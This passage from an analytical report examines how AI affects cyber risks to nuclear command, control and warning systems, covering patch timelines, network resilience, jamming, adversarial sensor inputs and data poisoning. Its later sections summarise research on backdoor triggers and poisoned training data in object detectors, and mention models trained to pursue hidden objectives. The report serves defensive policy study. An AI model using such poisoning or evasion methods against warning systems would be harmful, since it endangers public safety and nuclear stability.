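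If attackers need 60 days to exploit a flaw and defenders need 90 to fix it, the system is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days and the defenders' time to 60, exposure grows to 58 days, even though the defenders take a third less time than before. They would have to fix the flaw in 32 days to bring exposure back to 30.

| Case | Exploit ready | Repair in place | Days exposed |
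|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Day 60 | Day 90 | 30 |
| AI helps both sides | Day 2 | Day 60 | 58 |
| AI helps both, and repair takes 32 days | Day 2 | Day 32 | 30 |
| AI helps both, and defenders start 58 days early | Day 2 | Day 2 | 0 |

Repairing flaws will probably lag behind finding them. An investor in security companies told Goldstein that "remediation still moves at human speed" while discovery accelerates. Writing a patch is often quick, but someone then has to test it, approve it and install it on every affected machine.

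Each of those steps is harder in a nuclear system. A company can install a patch overnight and remove it if something breaks, but a faulty patch in a command network could block a launch order, so the need for positive control is a reason to hesitate. Engineers may have to recertify certified software after changing it, and old and new parts must keep working together. Goldstein quotes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks on power plants and water systems that have gone years without updates because of compatibility problems and the fear that one failure will cause others. Scattered records, like those of the Minuteman force, add to the delay.

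No public source gives the usual time to repair a software flaw in NC3. If repairs took 18 months, or about 540 days, and attackers needed 2 days to exploit a flaw, one that both sides found at the same time would leave the system exposed for about 538 days.

### Finding the flaws first

AI can reduce total exposure if defenders use it to find flaws before the equipment enters service. For example, a new system might have 20 flaws that both sides will eventually discover. Before AI, each flaw would be exposed for 30 days, for a total of 600 flaw-days. With AI on both sides, each would be exposed for 58 days, for a total of 1,160. But if defenders used AI to remove 18 of the flaws before deployment, the remaining 2 would produce only 116 flaw-days. Removing 10 would be enough to make the system slightly safer than it was before AI, with 580 flaw-days.

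A head start also helps with equipment already in service. Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a strong model before anything comparable was public. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI similarly treats the lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones, which anybody can download and run without safeguards, as time to prepare. The lag was 6 to 10 months in AISI's 2025 evaluations and has since shrunk to about four months. AISI cautions that open-weight models may take longer to match the more recent jumps.

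A 120-day head start would be ample for a company that installs patches in 60 days. The hypothetical command system needs 540 days, so the same head start would only cut its exposure from 538 days to 418. A hostile government may not have to wait for open-weight models, since it could have a capable model of its own or steal one.

Defenders can also lose access to their tools. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and to comply, the company temporarily disabled them for all customers. SecurityWeek reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts protested, saying it was dangerous to take away the best defensive tools while rivals were advancing. They also said the models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws. If so, controlling one company's product is less likely to preserve a head start. The NSA had permission to keep using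 Mythos on classified networks, according to The Next Web.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Philip Reiner heads the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. In *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a short talk that predates the 2026 models, he said his institute saw AI moving the advantage towards cyber defenders, except in phishing and deepfakes. Defenders normally lag behind, and he expected this opportunity to end fairly soon. He based this on his institute's research but gave no figures. He also warned that modernising nuclear command would give attackers more digital equipment to target, and that advanced AI inside it would bring its own vulnerabilities.

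In September 2026 Dave Chismon, one of the technology chiefs at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen to match. In early November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. He still expected an unprecedented rise in incidents, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

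Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that these attacks all used familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. They mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This increases the danger to organisations that neglect basic security, but it is weak evidence about whether AI would help a state enter a closely guarded command network. After the Zero Energy results, the agency went further, arguing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

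Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University doubts that there is one answer to whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments from earlier research that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do. Lohn adds 48 propositions about the general character of cyber conflict, then considers how advances in AI might change each of them. He identifies 44 likely effects, some helping attackers and others helping defenders. He calls his assessments preliminary and uncertain, and they rest on reasoning rather than experiments. He thinks it is more useful to ask which technologies and policies would move the balance towards defence than to ask who is ahead.

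### What would favour each side in nuclear command

Two arguments on Lohn's list seem to contradict each other: that attackers need only one success, and that they must get through every defence. In nuclear command, either could apply, depending on what the attacker wants. An enemy trying to stop a launch order would have to cut every route by which it travels, so redundancy strongly favours the defender. But one well-timed failure might be enough to make a leader doubt that an order would get through.

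Defenders of nuclear command networks have some advantages that companies lack. They decide how the network is built, including how far to isolate it. They can examine source code and designs that an attacker would first have to steal. Traffic on a command network is presumably more regular than on a company's, which should make odd behaviour easier for AI to spot. The current American modernisation also gives engineers a rare chance to search new software for flaws before it enters service.

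Using common commercial software would give up part of that advantage, because an attacker could buy a copy and have a model study it for months without touching the real network. A state could also collect exploits in peacetime and save them for a crisis, although a routine update might remove them first. Slow certification makes that less likely, because the system rarely changes.

Lohn also lists the defender's need for reliability among the attacker's advantages. An AI tool that attacks a network can fail many times and try again, provided nobody notices, but a tool that repairs one might cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Nuclear commands therefore have good reason to use AI freely to find flaws, where a false alarm wastes only an engineer's time, and much more cautiously to change software on systems that are on alert.

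A search that finds no flaws will also become outdated as models improve. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier its estimate had been eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models have since beaten its projections. If the 4.7-month pace continued for two years, the tasks would become about 34 times as long. Nuclear equipment can stay in service for decades, so its owners would have to repeat the search with each new generation of models and be able to install the repairs before an enemy ran the same search.

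## Which parts of a nuclear command network an attacker could reach

A flaw in one radar's software might remove a small part of a state's warning picture, while a flaw in the centre that processes data from every radar could remove most of it. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme at Stanford University, argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) that the layout of a network largely determines what a cyber attack can do to it and what kind of nuclear danger follows. She thinks earlier research mostly overlooked this.

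Network theorists call the connected points of a network nodes, the connections between them links, and a node with many links a hub. Schneider asks whether a nuclear network depends on a few large hubs or many small nodes, and whether it is entangled with conventional forces, meaning that the two share sensors, networks or weapons. She then considers three ways in which nuclear weapons might be used:

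- Deliberate use is part of a strategy. A state might strike first because it is confident that it has crippled its enemy's command system, or because it fears losing control of its own weapons.
- Inadvertent use grows out of a conventional war, usually because one side mistakes a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one.
- Accidental use happens without any decision to use nuclear weapons, for example because a crew misunderstands an order or a safety mechanism fails.

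| | Few large hubs, few routes between them | Many small nodes, many routes between them |
|---|---|---|
| **Entangled with conventional forces** | Highest risk of inadvertent use | Highest risk of accidental use |
| **Separate from conventional forces** | Highest risk of deliberate use | Most resilient to cyber attack, but least efficient and most expensive |

The reasoning depends on how certain an attacker can be of the result. If a nuclear command network is separate from conventional forces and has only a few hubs, the attacker knows what it is hitting and can expect widespread, lasting damage, so a first strike seems less risky. If those hubs also serve conventional forces, they become tempting targets in an ordinary war, and an attack intended to be limited may damage the other side's nuclear warning or control. If the network has many small nodes, no single target is worth much. But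 a large entangled network is so complicated that a failure in one place can have effects that neither the attacker nor the operators expected.

The safest layout, with many nodes kept separate from conventional forces, is expensive and also makes negative control harder. Negative control depends on very few people being able to issue a valid order, and dense networks are better at spreading information than at keeping it under tight control.

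Schneider presents these as hypotheses drawn from network theory, and nobody has tested the four-way scheme against real nuclear crises. A real command network also contains several of these layouts.

### How many losses a network can survive

Percolation theory, the mathematics of how clusters form and break up, shows how much a network's layout can matter. The example here illustrates the point but does not model NC3, whose layout is secret and certainly not random.

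Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, calculated when a randomly wired network falls apart as its nodes fail at random. For a large connected cluster to exist, a node reached along one link must on average have at least one other link leading onwards. The calculation uses a quantity called κ (kappa), which is the mean squared number of links per node divided by the mean number. A network with κ above 2 has a large cluster. Each failed node takes its links with it, and the cluster disappears when the share of nodes lost reaches

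1 − 1/(κ − 1).

If links are placed at random and each node has four on average, the mean of the squared number of links is 20 (the square of the mean, 16, plus a variance of 4). So κ is 20/4 = 5, and the network holds together until it has lost about 1 − 1/(5 − 1) = 75% of its nodes. With an average of two links, the threshold would be 50%.

Holding together does not mean working normally. A standard equation for random networks, S = 1 − e^(−cS), gives the share S of surviving nodes that still belong to the main cluster, where c is the average number of links each survivor has left. For the four-link network, it gives these results:

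| Nodes lost | Survivors still in the main cluster |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 25% | 94% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 70% | 31% |
| 75% | Almost none |

If every message in a network passes through a single hub, losing that hub can disable the whole network. Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, made this point in *On Distributed Communications* (1964), a study for the US Air Force of communications that could survive a nuclear attack. He simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations and found that three or four times the minimum number of links was enough to withstand very heavy attacks. Adding more links helped little. Stations that could use any surviving path also did much better than stations limited to three routes chosen in advance, which supports automatic rerouting, whether or not AI does it.

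The 75% figure applies only to random failures, and an attacker would choose its targets. The textbook Network Science estimates that a map of the internet would fragment after losing 92% of its nodes at random, but after losing only 16% if the best-connected nodes, or hubs, were removed first. For one email network, the figures were 92% and 4%. The gap arises because random failures seldom hit hubs, while an attacker who knows where they are can target them.

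The formula also assumes that nodes fail independently. If 80% of the nodes ran the same flawed software and an attacker could reach them all, one exploit could push the four-link network past its threshold.

### Sensors, hubs, weapons and command posts

The few satellites that once provided missile warning rarely supported conventional operations, so an enemy fighting a conventional war had little reason to attack them. Modern sensors are more numerous and varied, and many serve both nuclear and conventional missions. To disable a large share of them, an attacker would need a different exploit and means of access for each type. AI can also fill gaps left by missing sensors and discard readings that conflict with the rest. Schneider therefore expects attacks on individual sensors to achieve little.

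The same improvement makes data-processing sites more important. AI needs large amounts of data in compatible formats to combine readings from many sensors, and armed forces are moving that data into a few large processing centres and cloud databases. These hubs handle conventional and nuclear information together. An attack that disabled them could clear the way for a first strike, and a state that feared such an attack might put its forces on higher alert or authorise commanders in advance to use them.

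Disabling a hub for long would be difficult, because an important facility should have back-up power and manual alternatives. Schneider concludes that a temporary shutdown would mostly interest an attacker who was ready to strike at once. She is more worried about manipulated data, because operators who don't understand how the software produced its picture of the situation may stop trusting the whole picture after finding a small error.

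Running copies of the software at several sites would protect a state against losing a building, but not against a flaw that every copy shares.

Sensors have multiplied, while arms control, rising costs and the end of the Cold War have left the United States and Russia with fewer nuclear weapons. Aircraft often have both nuclear and conventional roles. Some states also rely on fewer kinds of delivery system. France has submarines and aircraft. Schneider lists Britain as having both too, but Britain retired its own air-dropped nuclear bombs in 1998 and now relies on submarines. If a state had only one kind of delivery system, a flaw in its shared design could threaten the entire force.

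The worst case in Schneider's analysis is a hidden weakness in a component that many weapons share, such as a computer chip. A state able to exploit it might believe it could strike first without facing retaliation. Getting such a component into an enemy's weapons would take years of preparation, and she considers success extraordinarily unlikely. A more plausible danger is that an attack on one aircraft or missile already on alert would cause a malfunction that its crew might mistake for the start of a war.

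Command posts are few, have few links and mostly send orders in one direction. This design makes them fragile, but governments accept that because it also stops rogue officers from giving launch orders. Schneider judges them the hardest targets to hack and the most dangerous if an attacker succeeded. Concern about losing them extends beyond hacking. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, warns of "a growing threat of nuclear decapitation" in its *Report Release Webinar* (2026). Decapitation means killing a country's leaders or cutting them off from their forces.

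### Why secret, reliable access is so hard

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist then at the University of Toronto, argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019) that it is very difficult to get into a nuclear command network secretly and control what happens there. Finding a flaw is a small part of the job. The attacker also needs detailed intelligence about that particular network, and specialists who understand the enemy's weapons as well as its computers. Commanders will want a rehearsal before they rely on the result. Someone must also predict how the enemy's crews will react when their equipment starts to fail, since they may switch to a back-up.

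Once inside, the attacker still has to follow the operation's progress, send new instructions and watch for signs that the enemy has noticed. If the enemy does notice, it can repair the flaw the attacker used, and the attacker may lose years of work.

Lindsay draws a comparison with Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged uranium-enrichment machines in Iran and that the United States and Israel reportedly created. Stuxnet took years of preparation and a great deal of intelligence to attack a fuel plant, and he expects an operational nuclear force to be a harder target.

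He concludes that terrorists and other non-state groups are unlikely to manage it. Even a capable state would want some protection in case the operation failed or the enemy discovered it, so the most likely attackers are other nuclear powers. He thinks the most dangerous pairing is a strong cyber power facing a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences, such as the United States and North Korea.

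Lindsay wrote this before AI models could take over a simulated company network unaided, as they did in the British government's 2026 test. AI probably weakens his points about the expertise and exploration time an attacker needs. It does less to reduce the need to rehearse on secret equipment or predict how a crew will behave. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption may therefore gain more from AI than one who must be certain that no missile will be fired in return.

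The effects of even a successful attack would probably not last. James Acton, a physicist who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks a "kill switch" that permanently disables an enemy's command system is fanciful, because the enemy would eventually find a way to send orders without the damaged electronics (*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, 2020). He thinks the best an attacker could hope for is a "pause button". States also have several overlapping command systems, which an attack would probably delay by different amounts. Even a short pause would help a state that planned to use it to destroy enemy missiles on the ground.

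### What isolation, old hardware and encryption protect

Keeping a network off the internet stops most intruders, including any AI agent that has no other way in. Three Russian experts, including a former general in the country's missile forces, wrote that Russia's nuclear command systems are isolated, highly protected and "in all probability, not vulnerable to cyber attacks", though they considered the radio channels that control satellites more vulnerable. Acton contrasts their view with that of Sergey Rogov, another influential Russian scholar, who called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats because they might paralyse the whole command system.

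A nuclear command network that is cut off from the internet can still have contact with other military systems. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and each of these could connect the nuclear and conventional command systems. The United States also uses some of the same warning and communications equipment for both. People can also bring infected equipment into a physically separate network. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached a plant that was not connected to the internet.

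Old hardware offers some protection because it has less software to attack. Warhead officials told the Government Accountability Office that current American nuclear weapons generally contain little information technology at risk. They warned that weapons due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more, according to HSToday's summary of the office's findings, *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*. The officials were describing the weapons themselves, but much of the network that controls them is already becoming digital.

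Old equipment is also harder to defend because it may lack modern safeguards and its makers may no longer supply repairs. Bernstein reported in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (3 December 2026) that American defence leaders were working to secure legacy hardware against cyber threats.

Encryption prevents an outsider from reading messages and, when combined with authentication, from forging them. This matters most for radio, which anyone within range can receive. But encryption can't stop an attacker from blocking a message, and it gives little protection if the attacker is already inside the computer where the message is written or read.

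### Supply chains and maintenance

Even an isolated system needs spare parts, software updates, test equipment and technicians from outside. Lindsay therefore counts the research, testing and purchasing behind nuclear command as part of what a state must protect. An attacker who compromised a supplier could place a hidden weakness in a system years before a crisis and leave it inactive until then.

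Redundancy is less useful against this kind of attack. If an enemy jams one of two radios on different frequencies, the other can still work, but both may fail together if they contain the same faulty chip. Lindsay therefore recommends varied equipment, but acknowledges that it makes a system much harder to integrate. It presumably also makes maintenance harder, which matters to an air force that already struggles to find parts for its old missiles.

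Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the Pentagon manages these risks. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) describes a planned audit of how effectively the department reduces cyber risks to its "high-risk" NC3 systems. The announcement is evidence of official concern, but it contains no findings.

### When spying looks like sabotage

An attacker can cause a nuclear crisis without reaching the nuclear system. In a conventional war, one side might attack satellites or communications equipment that the other uses to aim conventional weapons. If that equipment also carries nuclear warnings or orders, the victim may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming.

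Acton described two versions of this danger in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), one of which he calls "misinterpreted warning". If the United States were fighting Russia and believed its early-warning system was under cyber attack, it might suspect Russia of trying to weaken American missile defences, which use that system's data, in preparation for a nuclear strike. American policy in 2018 explicitly allowed a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems.

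The other is the "damage-limitation window". A state may plan to reduce the harm it would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before they are fired. If its sensors and communications start to fail, it may feel it has to act while it still can, even though its own missiles are safe.

Hacking can also make spying and sabotage hard to tell apart. Both begin with secret access to a computer, and leaders may have to respond before analysts can work out what a piece of malicious software does. Even if analysts establish that it can only collect information, the intruder could use the same access to send in something destructive. Acton adds that when a state discovers spying inside its network, it knows that some of its defences have failed. By contrast, a state photographed by a satellite usually doesn't learn whether its camouflage worked.

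The spying may be entirely defensive. In a crisis, each side wants to know whether the other is preparing to launch, and access to the other's network could provide reassurance that no other source can. But the same access might reveal where mobile missiles are hidden, so the side that discovers the intrusion has reason to fear an attack.

Malicious software aimed at a conventional network may also spread to a nuclear one without the attacker intending it, especially where the two are connected. AI could make such connections more common, because processing hubs work better with both conventional and nuclear data.

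A state could believe it was under cyber attack when nobody had touched its systems. A skilled attack might leave no visible trace, so finding no evidence of one would not be very reassuring. Acton notes that operators may also be tempted to blame hackers for a fault that would otherwise be their own responsibility. When American crews lost contact with 50 missiles in 2010, guards spent hours checking the silos for sabotage. In a war, the country's leaders might not have waited for the result.

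Fear of hacking could also lead governments to weaken negative control in advance. Acton suggests that a state might remove the electronic locks from its weapons for fear that an enemy could use them to block an authorised launch. It might also give launch authority to officers junior enough to pass on an order without electronic communications.

The evidence on past cyber operations is more encouraging. Schneider reviews studies of real incidents, conventional wars, wargames and surveys, and reports that cyber operations have not been associated with more violent crises. The *Introduction* to the journal issue containing her article notes that the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities against Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026. But neither country had nuclear weapons, so those cases are weak evidence of how a nuclear-armed state would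 react to an intruder in its command system.

Acton's argument holds even if hacking is hard, as long as leaders think an attack might have worked. The obstacles Lindsay describes may even add to the danger. A reliable attack requires a long period of spying first, so a state that discovers spying in its command network has good reason to wonder whether sabotage was planned next.

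## Jamming, false signals and corrupted data

Spying on or sabotaging a command network requires access to it, but jamming and spoofing may not, because radios and sensors have to accept outside signals to work. An attacker can also use adversarial inputs, which alter what a sensor picks up so that the AI system analyzing the data misreads it. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data used to train the system.

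| Method | Access the attacker needs | What operators would notice | Control most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | A transmitter within range of the receiver | Noise or silence, straight away | Positive |
| Spoofing | The same, plus knowledge of what the receiver accepts as real | A normal-looking signal, so perhaps nothing | Mostly negative |
| Adversarial inputs | A way to alter what the sensor picks up, and often some knowledge of the software | A confident wrong answer; the raw data may look normal or slightly odd | Either |
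| Data poisoning | A route to the training data or its supplier, possibly years in advance | Nothing until the error appears | Either |

Authentication protects messages against spoofing much better than it protects sensors. A crew can check a launch order against codes it holds, but a radar echo or a patch of infrared light carries no code, so operators can only check whether the signal fits with everything else they know.

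### Jamming in Ukraine

How easily an enemy could jam a nuclear command network depends on the kind of link. Schneider points out that a radio jammer has to be within range and that its transmissions give it away. Satellite ground stations are easier targets because many stay in one place. Cables are the most secure, at least on a state's own territory, because interfering with them takes physical access. But a commander can only use a cable where it surfaces.

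The war in Ukraine provides the best recent evidence of how jamming affects modern weapons. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping the MilTech War* that the accuracy of Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, fell from 70% to 6% under Russian electronic attack at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. The figure comes from an interview with experts at Dignitas, a Ukrainian group, not from a controlled test.

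Russia and Ukraine both adapted to jamming. Russia fitted its satellite-navigation receivers with antennas that largely defeat simple noise jamming, which pushed Ukraine towards spoofing them with false coordinates. Ukrainian drone radios diagnose interference as it happens and switch channels automatically, according to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*. Its technical team judged Russian forces far better at noise jamming than at systematic spoofing, and thought neither method had broken Ukraine's small-drone operations.

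The most effective responses to jamming avoided the radio link. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable appeared in 2024. Others use computer vision to steer themselves over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the link. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times as likely to succeed.

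Nuclear forces have had equivalents for decades in buried cables and in missiles that navigate by their own instruments. That is reassuring, but drones operate over short distances near a front line, and the war has not tested whether an enemy could jam every route a launch order can take.

### AI on both sides of a jammed link

A jammer has to detect a signal, identify it, choose a response and transmit. Older systems choose the response from a stored library, so they can't respond properly to a new kind of signal until specialists have recorded and analysed it. AI could recognise unfamiliar signals and design a response immediately. It could also help the side being jammed notice interference sooner and move the message to a clear frequency or another route.

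To illustrate this race with invented figures, suppose a radio changes frequency every 10 seconds and a jammer needs 8 seconds to find it again. The jammer then blocks the link for 2 seconds in every 10, or 20% of the time. If AI cuts the search to 2 seconds, the jammer blocks the link 80% of the time. If AI also lets the radio change frequency every 2.5 seconds, the figure returns to 20%.

A launch order is short and travels by several routes, which helps the defender. If a crew had ten independent chances to receive it, jamming that blocked 20% of attempts would stop all ten about one time in 10 million. Jamming that blocked 80% would stop all ten 11% of the time. Both figures assume that no single jammer can affect several chances at once.

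Most of the public evidence for AI in electronic warfare consists of plans. The US Air Force requested $44.3 million for fiscal 2026 for a new programme that would use AI to analyse enemy signals and choose electronic attacks in real time, according to HigherGov's *Cognitive Electromagnetic Warfare*, a summary of the budget line. The money would also pay for jamming pods that drones could carry. The Air Force hopes to have a formal acquisition programme by fiscal 2028. The summary contains no test results. Kostiuk and colleagues, writing after four years of electronic warfare in Ukraine, still list jammers that choose their own frequencies and protocols as something the country must plan for.

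Official tests can be less favourable than budget requests. FlightGlobal reported that the Pentagon's independent test office found the US Navy's Next Generation Jammer performed at least as well as its predecessor against the threats on its test ranges, but judged it unsuitable for operations at the time, mainly because it was unreliable. The finding was about the hardware, not AI. Comparable findings on AI jammers may be slow to appear. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites the congressional auditors at GAO, who found that staff cuts had left the test office short of expertise in electronic warfare. The office oversaw 173 weapons programmes in May 2025 and later dropped 90 of them, some because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them.

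Kostiuk and colleagues warn that jammers can cut off their own side's communications, so units sometimes have to coordinate jamming down to the platoon level. An AI jammer that changed frequency faster than staff could coordinate might block friendly warning data or orders, especially where nuclear and conventional forces share links.

Defensive software looks for departures from normal traffic, and an attacker can exploit this by using AI to generate signals that look normal. Johnson (2022) argues in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* that such synthetic data threaten both rule-based and learned methods of detecting an attack.

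### Fooling a trained system

Many public experiments on adversarial inputs concern driverless cars, which combine cameras, radar and lasers somewhat as a warning centre combines satellites and radars. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five systems that merge camera and radar data. They digitally altered recordings of real driving, changing the camera images in eight ways and the radar data in three. They never altered both at once, so one sensor always supplied accurate data. Their simulated attacker had no access to the systems' internal workings.

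Moderate blurring or distortion of the camera images caused the cars' systems to make severe errors in detecting objects and judging distances, and the intact radar data did not correct them. Altering the radar data did less harm. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the systems combined their inputs, relying heavily on the detailed camera images and filtering or down-weighting the sparse radar readings.

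An attacker might instead send matching false signals to both sensors. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the sensors of driverless cars and found that most dealt with a single sensor. They then simulated a combined attack using an infrared laser and false signals to a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The false readings agreed, so the software accepted a phantom object that defences built for either sensor alone would have missed. The simulation does not establish that anyone could coordinate the two signals on a real road.

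Such coordination is harder when the sensors work on different physical principles. *AdvDyn* (2026) explains that patterns designed to fool ordinary cameras do not work on thermal sensors, which detect emitted heat rather than colour. An attacker therefore needs a separate trick for each type of sensor, although *AdvDyn* also describes one for thermal sensors. The American rule that satellite and radar warnings should confirm each other benefits in the same way.

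Defences can work too, at least against attacks their designers know about. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), infrared patterns defeated existing defences in digital and physical trials. A new detector, built specifically to catch that attack, then achieved an F1 score of up to 99%, a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. This result is little evidence of how well the detector would handle a different attack.

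### Poisoning the data beforehand

*Securing AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes untargeted poisoning, which lowers a system's overall accuracy, from targeted poisoning, which causes errors only on chosen inputs. Testers would probably notice a general decline in accuracy. A targeted attack is harder to catch because the system behaves normally until it encounters a particular trigger.

Results differ on how much bad data this takes. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack's success rate rose with the share of training images containing the trigger and levelled off above about 0.9%, or 90 images in a set of 10,000. The detector's normal performance stayed stable.

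*BadDet+* (2026) reports much less success. Attackers could not make a detector overlook an object by corrupting the data alone; they also had to manipulate the training process. An existing method for making a detector mislabel an object did work through data alone, but on only two of the detector designs, and only when attackers had poisoned more than half the training data. The two papers used different triggers and detectors, which may explain much of the gap. On this evidence, an enemy who wanted a warning system to overlook a missile would need access to the contractor's training process as well as its data.

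Poisoning is worrying partly because users may never see the manipulated material. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for the Israeli think tank INSS, observes that they may encounter only its effects, inside an analytic tool or a search result. Shanahan's worry about unlabelled AI output reaching a president applies to manipulated models as well as faulty ones. Researchers disagree about how well defenders can prevent tampering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some expect ordinary security measures to protect AI systems, while others have already trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives.

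Missile warning is unusual in that the adversary produces some of the training data. American software is presumably trained to recognize Russian launches partly on data from Russian tests. A speculative risk is that Russia could make those tests unrepresentative, though its own engineers would then learn less from them.

### What the experiments can say about warning systems

None of these experiments used a missile-warning satellite or radar. Changing what a satellite detects from a missile's exhaust is a very different task from putting a sticker on a road sign. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that most published attacks rely on calculations about the target model that real attackers may not use. Zhou and colleagues did not rely on such calculations, but they edited the recordings directly, which an enemy outside the system could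 not do.

The lack of real attack data makes it hard to train warning software and to judge its defences. Developers of driverless cars can at least compare their defences with millions of miles of ordinary driving. The experiments are therefore useful for identifying kinds of failure, such as relying too much on one sensor, but their success rates should not be applied to nuclear warning. *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* (Johnson and Krabill, 2020) called AI's impact on nuclear security "largely theoretical", and the public evidence on attacks against AI in warning systems still supports that description.

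### Why independence matters more than numbers

In the earlier example with invented error rates, a joint alarm from two independent sensors had about a 50% chance of being real. Now suppose that both sensors send their data through the same processing component, and that a fault in it makes both raise a false alarm in one of every 10,000 periods.

Over a million periods, the component adds 100 false joint alarms to the one that happens by coincidence. The chance that a joint alarm is real therefore falls to 0.98 divided by 101.98, or about 1%.

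More sensors do not help if they all depend on that component:

| Sensors that must all agree | Chance the alarm is real if they are independent | Chance the alarm is real if they share the component |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1% |
| 4 | Over 99.99% | 1% |

A third independent sensor would remove nearly all the doubt, but one connected to the shared component would remove almost none. The component would have to be far more reliable than the sensors to do no harm. Even if it caused a false joint alarm only once in a million periods, a thousandth of each sensor's false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm from both sensors was real would fall from about 50% to 33%.

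That level of reliability is very hard to demonstrate. By a standard statistical rule, engineers would need about 3 million periods without a fault to be 95% confident that the true fault rate was below one in a million. If each period lasted an hour, that would take more than 340 years. Simulated tests would be quicker, but they only cover the faults that engineers thought to include.

In a crisis that made an attack a thousand times more likely, a joint alarm from two independent sensors would be false about once in a thousand times, but with the shared component it would be false about once in eleven. Even the higher rate assumes that the fault occurs at random. An enemy able to trigger it would choose the moment when officers were most likely to believe the alarm, so the component's past record would be a poor guide to whether the alarm was false.

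### When operators stop believing the data

Schneider thinks attacks that undermine trust in data are the most likely and most dangerous cyber threat to nuclear stability. She considers the algorithms that sort warning data especially easy to manipulate, and expects attackers to gain more access as armed forces learn to deliver malicious code by radio. She fears that if operators lost faith in their data while nuclear forces were on alert, the confusion could lead to accidental use of nuclear weapons.

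The shared-component example suggests that this distrust could be rational. Officers who learned that an enemy might have tampered with the component would have good reason to lower their estimate from 50% towards 1%, even if nobody had touched it. One visible error, or a credible rumour of one, might be enough to make them suspect tampering. The officers would then give a true warning the same low rating as a false one, and a leader could lose the few minutes available for a decision. This would harm positive control even if every message got through.

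It is less clear that distrust would lead to a launch. Schneider cites wargames and past false alarms in which people were extremely cautious about nuclear warnings, particularly when they suspected hacking. On that evidence, someone who doubted a warning would more often wait than fire. The danger of accidental use seems to come mainly from steps a government may take beforehand if it expects its warnings to be unreliable, such as raising its forces' alert level or delegating launch authority.

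Telling operators to be more sceptical would not help much. Johnson and Krabill note that people who cannot see how an AI system reached its answer may trust it too much or too little. They describe a fictional attack in which a targeting system mistakes an airliner for a military aircraft, and the human supervisors do not catch the error in time even though it is "unlikely to fool the human eye". They also report that NORAD's operators have less than three minutes to assess the first signs of an attack.

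The best reply to Schneider, which she partly accepts, is that software can spot and discard false data by comparing many varied sensors. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025), a study of ships, similarly concludes that poisoning one sensor is not enough to fool a system that checks several, because the false reading would conflict with other evidence such as a vessel's position.

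That reply works well against a single bad source. It fails if data from all the sensors passes through the same faulty software, or if an attacker can make several sensors give the same false reading. Schneider also makes exceptions for sensors bought in quantity from one vendor and for warnings that only a few sensors can provide. The second exception covers the start of any missile attack on the United States. In Blair's timeline, the president's briefing begins before the ground radars can confirm or contradict the infrared satellites.

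Software that discards readings that don't fit might discard the only true warning, because readings from the first sensor to detect a real attack from an unexpected direction would conflict with all the others. Showing operators the rejected reading would reduce that risk, but they would have to judge it in the same three minutes.

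## Left-of-launch attacks: stopping missiles before they are fired

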